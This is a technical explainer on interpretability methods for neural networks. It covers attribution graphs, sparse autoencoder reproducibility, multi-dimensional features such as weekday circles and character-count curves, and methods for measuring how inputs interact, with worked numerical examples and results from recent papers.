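The weight measures how well the source's write direction matches the target's read direction. Suppose a source has an activation of 3 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and the target reads along (1, 0.5). The weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the edge is 3 × 1 = 3. If another feature contributes −1 and a token embedding contributes 0.5, the target receives a total of 2.5 and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

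The edges add up exactly because the method fixes attention and the rescaling factors at their values for the prompt. If attention passes on only half of a source's vector, the method halves the weight.

In some prompts, though, the reason the model attended to a token is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model continues with "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B and not to the reason B was correct.

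The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the feedforward blocks from that layer onwards. This shortens the graphs: in two graphs of the same prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with transcoders that handle each layer separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But the separate version also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other in turn, which the shorter graph leaves out even if it happens in the original model.

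A full graph can have millions of edges. To shrink it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They calculate each node's influence by multiplying these values along each path from the node to the output and adding up the products, then drop the nodes with the least influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, while the graph explains 20% less of the behavior. Because of the absolute values, a node can rank highly even if its positive and negative effects cancel.

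To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes to the original model and its linear replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

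Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model answered, a researcher would need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph doesn't show them because they are inactive. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method, describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

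### One component can distort the results

Variance still affects the training error of sparse autoencoders, even though they don't rank directions by variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much this matters in language models, where massive activations can put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along the first principal component.

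They split the total variance into the share w along the first component and the rest, which they call content. The unexplained fraction of the total is then

w × unexplained fraction of first component + (1 − w) × unexplained fraction of content

The autoencoders rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The unexplained fraction of the content is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, this multiplier was about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained.

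The first component also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. They measured a feature's importance by setting its strength to zero and checking how much worse the model predicted text. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a direction whose dot product with it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

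This happens because a single direction can be built in many ways. Suppose the activation vector is (10, 0, 0). One autoencoder could learn the direction (1, 0, 0) and use it at strength 10. Another could learn (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and use each at strength 8.33, so that the second entries cancel. A third could learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three rebuild the vector exactly and stay within a limit of 64 features. But the dot product of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) is only 0.36, so they don't count as the same feature.

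Cancellation also explains why these features look so important. If we remove (0.6, −0.8, 0), the rebuilt vector becomes (5, 6.67, 0), which has a large value in the second dimension, where the original had zero. To test whether this causes the harm, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that was perpendicular to the first component. In four models, removing that part alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the harm.

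A penalty on total strength should discourage such solutions, because two slanted features need a total strength of 16.7 where one aligned feature needs 10. Adding this penalty to the TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in error. However, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up most of the top 50. The three-dimensional example doesn't explain why the penalty made these features reproducible instead of replacing them with aligned ones.

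The main correction is to subtract the first component from the activations, train the autoencoder on what remains and add the component back afterwards. A simpler one leaves an existing autoencoder alone and excludes features from the ranking if their squared dot product with the first component is at least 0.01. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred in another run:

| Model | Variance on first component | All features | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 after retraining |
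|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

Retraining also reduced the content error by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. In GPT-2, the top features that remained after the exclusion had about an eighth of the average effect of the original top 50, so most of the original features' apparent importance came from the cancellation.

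Setting strengths to zero accounts for much of the instability in GPT-2 and less of it in Pythia-1.4B. When the researchers instead replaced each active strength with another positive value of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top features recurred even without the correction, compared with only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's.

Many published autoencoders are also less affected, because their developers rescaled the activations or removed extreme ones before training. Even after the correction, between 32% and 56% of all features, depending on the model, failed to recur in another run, so a researcher who names a feature should check that it appears in more than one run.

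### Features of the activations or of the model?

A network may not use a feature even if it is reproducible. The forum post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders find features of the activations, which are not necessarily features of the model. Activations contain patterns from the data whether or not later layers use them, and a method that examines only one layer can't determine which patterns are used.

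In one of the post's examples, a layer has four perpendicular directions, for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", and the activation vector for a blue square is "blue" plus "square". Later layers read color and shape separately. A dictionary of these four properties needs two active features for each picture, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary of the four combinations, such as "blue square", needs only one, with a strength of 1.41. Both rebuild every picture exactly, so training the autoencoder favors the combinations, which have the lower total strength. With ten colors and ten shapes, training would favor 100 combinations over the 20 properties that the network uses.

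In the comments on the post, one reader objected that we could tell from the activations alone that the space splits into color and shape because, for example, the difference between a blue and a red square equals the difference between a blue and a red circle. The reply was that the model might not use this split even if it is present in the activations. They agreed that the argument isn't conclusive.

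Changing a sparse autoencoder's feature can change a network's behavior even if the network never uses that feature as a unit. Suppose the output is 3 times the projection onto "blue", and the autoencoder's dictionary has a feature for "blue square". Removing that feature when the input is a picture of a blue square lowers the output from 3 to 0, although the output depends only on "blue". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cites evidence that changing such features affects behavior to suggest that they capture genuine computational structure. This evidence shows that the features contain something the network uses, but not that the network divides it up in the same way as the dictionary.

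How much this matters depends on the purpose. With the "blue square" feature, we can correctly predict what happens if we remove it, which may be enough for monitoring or editing a model. The feature is less useful for explaining the model, because the explanation would list "blue square" and "blue circle" as separate causes of the same effect and leave out that the network responds to blue.

Other replies use more information about the computation. Transcoders do this to some extent, since they have to reproduce what a block does to its input. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes the features of an existing autoencoder and uses the model's weights to calculate which components each feature reads from and writes to. The paper objects that the usual descriptions summarize the texts on which a feature is active and can't specify what would change if we suppressed it. Describing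 features through the weights answers that objection, but the method could describe a "blue square" feature as easily as a "blue" one.

A more radical option is to divide the network's weights, instead of its activations, into a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a method that does this for language models. Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks, including mechanisms that acted on features in superposition. They also found the attention heads that continue a repeated phrase in a small transformer, the "Aunt Sally" behavior that attribution graphs miss. The paper says that prior methods had several important shortcomings and that its own method addresses only some of them.

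Weights are also ambiguous, as *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out. We can split a matrix that doubles every two-dimensional vector into one part that doubles along (1, 0) and another that doubles along (0, 1), or use any other perpendicular pair, and nothing in the weights favors one pair over another. PCA has the same ambiguity with three features in a plane. If the activations only ever contain features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first split is the natural one, but we need to look at the activations to know that. The paper therefore decomposes weights and activations together. It identifies each part of the weights by the activation features it reads or writes, so the parts are only as good as those features. It reports interpretable parts that researchers can edit in models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

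## What if a feature is not a single direction?

The methods so far assume that each feature has its own direction, even if the directions overlap. This assumption fits the days of the week poorly, because they form a cycle. A straight line running from Monday to Sunday puts those two days at opposite ends, even though they are next to each other in the cycle.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer represents the days as seven equally spaced points on a circle, with Monday at angle zero:

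| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Both coordinates have a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is zero. PCA finds the plane that contains the circle, but the variance is equal in every direction within that plane, so the axes are arbitrary and neither one represents a day. The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. The second has a different value for every day but puts the days in the wrong order, starting with Saturday, Sunday and Friday.

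A linear probe can still detect any single day. Monday's projection onto (1, 0) is 1 and the next highest is about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. Seven such probes would identify all the days, but no single probe would show that the days form a cycle.

The vector from one day to the next is different for each pair of days. Tuesday minus Monday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and has turned back towards Wednesday. Moving one day later means rotating the vector by 51 degrees, and adding a fixed vector can't do that for every day. A matrix can perform this rotation, so later layers can still use linear operations to calculate with the circle.

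### What linear methods keep and lose

Some features may occupy a subspace with more than one dimension. For example, a layer could represent a town's location in a plane, with latitude along one direction and longitude along another. Linear methods still work well here, because they can find the plane, read any coordinate in it and remove it. But if the axes are arbitrary, we should attribute the output to the plane as a whole, because each axis's contribution depends on which axes we choose. Suppose the vector is (3, 1) and the output is the first coordinate plus twice the second, which is 5. The two axes contribute 3 and 2. If we use the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead, the contributions are 5.72 and −0.72, which still add up to 5.

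Other features lie on a curve or surface inside a subspace, as the weekdays do. Linear methods can find the subspace but not the shape within it. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the center of the circle and far from all seven days. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) gives an example with a surface. In six of seven open models, a linear model could predict an object's position in the night sky from the top principal components, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. This works because a sphere fits in a three-dimensional subspace, but most points in that subspace lie off the sphere and don't correspond to any position in the sky.

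A linear method can miss a feature completely if the feature's meaning depends on a vector's size or on which region of the space the vector falls in.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be two separate features. The coordinates of a point on a circle, however, depend on each other no matter how we rotate the circle. In our example, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

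To search for such features, they grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and ran PCA on the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the feature was present, so the complete shape is closer to a cone.

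They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions right despite having the circle, so a circle in the activations doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

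For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They moved the starting day to another position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral determines the day from the angle.

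### A ring or seven points?

If the circle is a continuous ring, the points between two days should mean something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activation vectors for the seven days in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations along this curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved them in a straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. Across days, months, letters and ages, the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces by 2.8 times as much on average with straight lines as with curves.

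Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment at layer 2 of the same model, so that many more layers processed the change. The output stayed almost constant near each day and changed rapidly in between. At layer 28 the output changed more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues explain that a change so close to the output passes almost directly into the next-token scores, so a smooth result there provides little evidence about the representation.

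Gupta and colleagues also looked at whether the gaps between days represent anything. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a day shifts its vector slightly towards the day before. They found similar shifts, but these were at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

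Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As a text made the day less certain, its vector mostly moved towards the center of the circle, without turning towards the other day. In about 33,000 excerpts from the web, the vectors also formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that each context caused in the vectors for all seven days.

The weekday circle therefore looks more like seven points in calendar order than a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues note that this might be because days are discrete, and that a continuous property such as color could behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that outputs change smoothly along fitted curves for color and temperature. But the weekday results show that smooth outputs alone are weak evidence of a continuous representation.

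Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that models can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. Engels and colleagues' experiments show that the plane carries the starting day, but not that the model adds days by rotation.

### Counting characters on a curve

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters are already on the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The average activation vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to explain 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a feature is a single direction.

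A spiral shows how both results can be true. Suppose the vector for a count t is (cos t, sin t, 0.1t). A probe can read t perfectly from the third coordinate, but 99% of the squared distance between nearby points on the spiral comes from the other two. Removing only the probe's direction would leave most of the representation in place.

The twisting shape is not strong evidence by itself, because PCA produces waves from any smooth sequence. Gurnee and colleagues show that similar ripples appear whenever many points that resemble only their neighbors have to fit into a few dimensions. Their interventions are better evidence. Zeroing the projection onto the six-dimensional subspace substantially hurt performance only when the next token was a line break. Within the same subspace, replacing the average vector for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

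To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a line, the network would need some extremely long vectors, whereas vectors on a curve can be well separated and still have similar lengths. The network can also rotate a curve, which is useful because some attention heads compare the current count with the line width by taking a dot product.

To see how this could work, suppose counts and widths lie on a unit circle and each character adds 2 degrees, so a width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 45 is at 90. If a head rotates every count by 10 degrees, the count of 45 lines up with the width and their dot product is 1. A count of 10 moves to 30 degrees, and its dot product with the width is only 0.34. The dot product is therefore largest just before the line of text is full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, the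 dot product would multiply one by the other and would not peak near the limit.

### When size carries the meaning

Suppose a network stores a pair of tokens by adding the first at full size and the second at a tenth of its size. If "A" is (1, 0) and "B" is (0, 1), the four possible pairs are:

| Pair | Vector |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

These points lie on a straight line in the order shown. The second token alternates between A and B along the line, so no linear probe can read it. But the network can read the first token from the larger coordinate, subtract that token's vector, and then read the second token from what is left. For AB, subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.1), which is B's vector scaled by 0.1.

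Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this kind of storage in small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep everything in a single memory vector. The networks learned to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The researchers then tried to change the stored tokens in three ways. Two used a form of distributed alignment search to find a linear subspace for each token's position, or for each pair of neighboring tokens. The third added the difference between the new token and the old one, scaled according to its position. In our example, adding 0.1 × (B − A) to AA gives AB. The table shows how often each method produced the intended sequence:

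| Size of memory vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled difference also works on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success doesn't prove that a network stores positions by size. The failure of both linear searches on the smallest networks is more informative. To check whether those networks were too small for the search, the researchers trained others of the same size that didn't receive their own previous outputs as input, and the search succeeded on them.

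The results from probes were consistent with this. For networks with a memory of 64 numbers, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed the tokens one at a time recovered it almost perfectly.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks store positions by size because they lack room for a separate direction for every token in every position. That would take about 300 directions, while storing positions by size takes only 30. But the network can then retrieve the tokens only in order. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test this.

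### Regions as units

An older proposal replaces directions with regions of activation space. If a network's only nonlinear step is to replace negative numbers with zero, the network is linear within any region where the same units stay active. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) suggested using these regions, called polytopes, as the units of explanation.

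Scaling an activation can change the direction of the activation vector in later layers. Suppose an activation a feeds two units, max(0, a) and max(0, a − 2). If a is 1, the next layer's vector is (1, 0). Scaling a to 4 activates the second unit and makes the vector (4, 2), which points in a different direction.

In GPT-2 and an image classifier, Black and colleagues found that most clusters of nearby activations had a single meaning. Grouping activations by which later units they switched on also brought similar examples together. But most directions found by non-negative matrix factorization had a single meaning too, so these experiments gave little reason to abandon directions. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, so a researcher has to merge many of them to get a usable description.

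Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead learn a manageable number of regions from the activations themselves. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, gives each region a center and its own set of directions:

activation vector ≈ center + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

The directions w₁, w₂, … belong to one region, and z₁, z₂, … measure how far the vector lies from the region's center along each of them. The method models each region as a bell-shaped cloud that spreads mostly along these directions, with a little random noise in every unit. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new vector, the method calculates the probability that it came from each region, and if several are plausible, it averages their descriptions, weighted by these probabilities.

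This would solve our two-token example. One region could contain AA and AB, centered at (1.05, 0.05), and the other could contain BA and BB, centered at (0.05, 1.05). In both regions, the projection of the offset from the center onto (0.71, −0.71) is 0.07 if the second token is A and −0.07 if it is B. A longer sequence would be much harder, because we would need a region for every way it could begin.

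Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on two language models and gave each region ten directions. They also tested the method on a benchmark for locating information. Each test patches the parts of an activation vector that seem to carry a known property and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The properties were a place's continent, language or country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. These are the accuracies in percent:

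| Model and property | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Individual units | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
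| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder in all eight cases and PCA in seven. Distributed alignment search beat the mixture in six. The mixtures for this test were trained on the benchmark's own training data, which may have given them an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text.

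The researchers then repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B using only the centers of the regions. The scores for continent, language and country barely changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. The region therefore seems to carry most of the geographical information, while the answer position depends on where a vector lies within its region.

A region doesn't always match a whole concept. A language model classified 61% of 670 regions as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors. A researcher may therefore have to combine several regions to cover a concept such as "emotions". The directions within a region are also arbitrary, like principal components with equal variances.

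### Is a multi-dimensional feature still linear?

In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argues that features don't have to be one-dimensional to be linear in the sense that matters. He asks instead that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature change its intensity but not its meaning.

A weekday circle can meet both conditions. We can add Monday's vector to the vectors for other features, and (2, 0) can represent a stronger Monday. Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty made the weekday vectors shorter without turning them much, which fits this view. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

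Olah says that most existing methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that researchers would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add and scale linearly. The small recurrent networks are a counterexample because the same direction represents a token in one position when the vector is larger and in another when it is smaller. To show this in a language model, a researcher would need an intervention that works by changing the vector's size, linear searches that fail to find the same property, and a control showing that those searches can succeed.

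In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith warns that people can rescue such hypotheses by making the definition of a feature vaguer. Olah's version avoids this to some extent because Olah states what would refute it.

He also suggests a test for whether to treat several directions as one multi-dimensional feature. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favors a single continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues got poor results from a similar test on the weekdays, so we could also describe the weekdays as seven overlapping directions in a plane. Describing character counts this way would take 150 directions, and a single curve is a much shorter description.

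## What do additive scores miss when inputs act together?

A feature can have its own direction and still affect the output only in combination with other features. The "New York" direction from an earlier section was active only if a text contained both words. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave each word a score of 0.5, but a function that works quite differently can produce the same scores.

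### AND, OR and exclusive-or

The "New York" function, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), computes an AND. Compare it with an OR,

h = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

which could describe a direction that is active if a text mentions Manhattan, Brooklyn or both. A third function, exclusive-or, is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is present:

| First input | Second input | AND | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
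| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can explain the OR at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline. Along the straight path between them, h rises until the halfway point and then stays at 1, so each gradient averages 0.5 and each input gets an integrated gradients score of 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which we can add the inputs. For the OR, the input added first gets all the credit, so each input again scores 0.5. For the AND, the input added second gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are the same as for the OR, even though removing one input lowers the AND from 1 to 0 and leaves the OR unchanged.

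With exclusive-or, the first input we add raises the output to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, even though changing either input alone would flip the output.

Sobol indices divide the output's variance over many inputs into shares for individual inputs and their interactions. When each input is present half the time, independently of the other, the indices separate exclusive-or from AND and OR, but they can't separate AND from OR. Both AND and OR have a first-order index of 1/3 for each input, with the remaining 1/3 for the interaction. For exclusive-or, the output averages ½ whether or not a given input is present, so both first-order indices are 0 and all the variance lies in the interaction.

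### Measuring an interaction

To tell all three apart, we can subtract the inputs' separate effects from their joint effect:

interaction = [h(1, 1) − h(0, 0)] − [h(1, 0) − h(0, 0)] − [h(0, 1) − h(0, 0)]

| Function | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A positive interaction means the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, while a negative one means they duplicate or cancel each other. If the function just adds up separate contributions, the interaction is zero. The same formula works for two internal directions if we ablate each one alone and then both at once.

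The sign of the interaction depends on the baseline. Suppose we compare a text that contains only "York" with a baseline that contains only "New". Adding "York" to the baseline raises the AND to 1, removing "New" leaves it at 0, and doing both also leaves it at 0. The interaction is therefore −1 instead of 1.

### More than two inputs

The interaction between two inputs can depend on whether a third is present. Suppose a function is 1 if a text contains all three words of "New York City" and 0 otherwise. The interaction between "New" and "York" is then 0 without "City" and 1 with it.

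The Shapley interaction index averages over these cases. It puts the inputs in random order, treating the pair as a single item, and measures the interaction when only the inputs ahead of the pair are present. "City" comes before the pair in half of the orders, so the index for "New" and "York" is 0.5. The index also equals the increase in the Shapley value of "New" when "York" is always present instead of always absent.

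*Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that these indices no longer add up to the output once they include pairs. For the two-word AND, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 and the interaction is 1, so the total is 2, but the output is 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores completeness. When limited to pairs, its method scores each single input by the effect of adding it alone to the baseline. It scores each pair by the interaction measured when only the inputs ahead of both members are present, averaged over random orders. The scores for the two inputs and their pair are then 0, 0 and 1 for AND; 1, 1 and −1 for OR; and 1, 1 and −2 for exclusive-or.

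For "New York City", each of the three pairs of words gets a score of 1/3. The scores add up to 1, but they make it look as if three pairs act separately, when the function requires all three words. The paper acknowledges that the scores for its largest groups also include the effects of larger groups it doesn't score. Scoring groups of three would assign the full score to the triple, but would make the explanation longer.

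Sampling orders reduces the computation, as it does for Shapley values, but there can still be too many groups to score. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, while 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. In their applications, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Shapley values or integrated gradients to select the important inputs, then calculated interactions only among those. This shortcut would miss an exclusive-or, because both of its inputs have scores of zero.

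### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs by applying the method to its own scores. The score of input i is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second round can divide it among them. For two different inputs i and j, this gives

(xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²h/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline. The second derivative measures how the sensitivity to one input changes with the other. Each input also keeps a term of its own, and all the terms together satisfy completeness.

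We can calculate these terms by hand if we replace our three functions with smooth ones that have the same values at the four corners. For x₁x₂, the integrated gradients score of the first input is x₁x₂/2. The second round splits this score equally, so at (1, 1), 0.25 goes to the first input alone and 0.25 to its interaction with the second input.

| Function | Each input's own term | Both interaction terms together | Total |
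|---|---|---|---|
| AND: x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The interactions have the same signs as before but are half as large. Even for the AND, where neither input has any effect alone, half of the output goes to the inputs' own terms. "Interaction" therefore means something slightly different in the two methods.

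The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they are undefined, so the formula would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU, max(0, z), with a smooth approximation, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, without retraining the network. With a smaller β, the kinks are smoother and the integral can be approximated in fewer steps, but the function is further from the original.

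Integrated Hessians can calculate all the pairwise terms by differentiating through the network, which graphics processors do efficiently. For a network with 500 inputs, the researchers estimated that the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours on 1,000 examples, even with only 200 samples for each estimate. With few inputs, integrated Hessians were slower than the alternatives. In tests on artificial data with known interactions, the results plotted in the main text show that integrated Hessians found the largest interactions sooner than every method except the sampled Shapley index.

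Interactions can show why two models disagree. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", a transformer predicted a positive review and a smaller convolutional network predicted a negative one. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

### Searching among a thousand inputs

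Integrated Hessians stop at pairs and need access to the network's gradients. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for larger groups by masking parts of the input and recording only the output. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. For two inputs, let s be 1 if an input is masked and −1 if it is present:

- AND = 0.25 − 0.25s₁ − 0.25s₂ + 0.25s₁s₂
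- OR = 0.75 − 0.25s₁ − 0.25s₂ − 0.25s₁s₂
- Exclusive-or = 0.5 − 0.5s₁s₂

This is a Fourier transform for functions of yes-or-no inputs, and it explains the earlier results. Shapley values depend only on terms with an odd number of inputs, so they leave out the last term in each line, whose sign differs between AND and OR. Sobol indices depend on the squares of the coefficients, so they lose that sign.

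A function of 1,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each set of masks merges the terms into a limited number of sums. If a sum contains only one large term, shifting the masks flips its sign in a pattern that identifies the term's inputs. SPEX then uses the identified terms to help separate the others.

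SPEX can measure interactions among about 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20. In a film review with the phrase "never fails to impress", methods that score single words gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX found that the two words work as a pair. For a question about a 128-sentence text, the most important group of three sentences SPEX found was the same group that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

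SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to about a tenth. It trains a simpler model, made of many small decision trees, to predict the network's output from the mask, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important groups usually contain smaller important groups. On two tasks, removing one input from an important group left a group that was also among the most important more than 80% of the time.

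Exclusive-or doesn't follow this pattern, since it has a term for the pair and none for either input alone. In simulations, the trees did worse on functions like this. The researchers' evidence for the pattern comes from groups that SPEX found, so it provides little information about interactions that SPEX might miss.

Butler and colleagues also applied their method inside a network. They switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Llama kept more of its accuracy when the researchers used these results, rather than a linear model, to choose which heads to remove.

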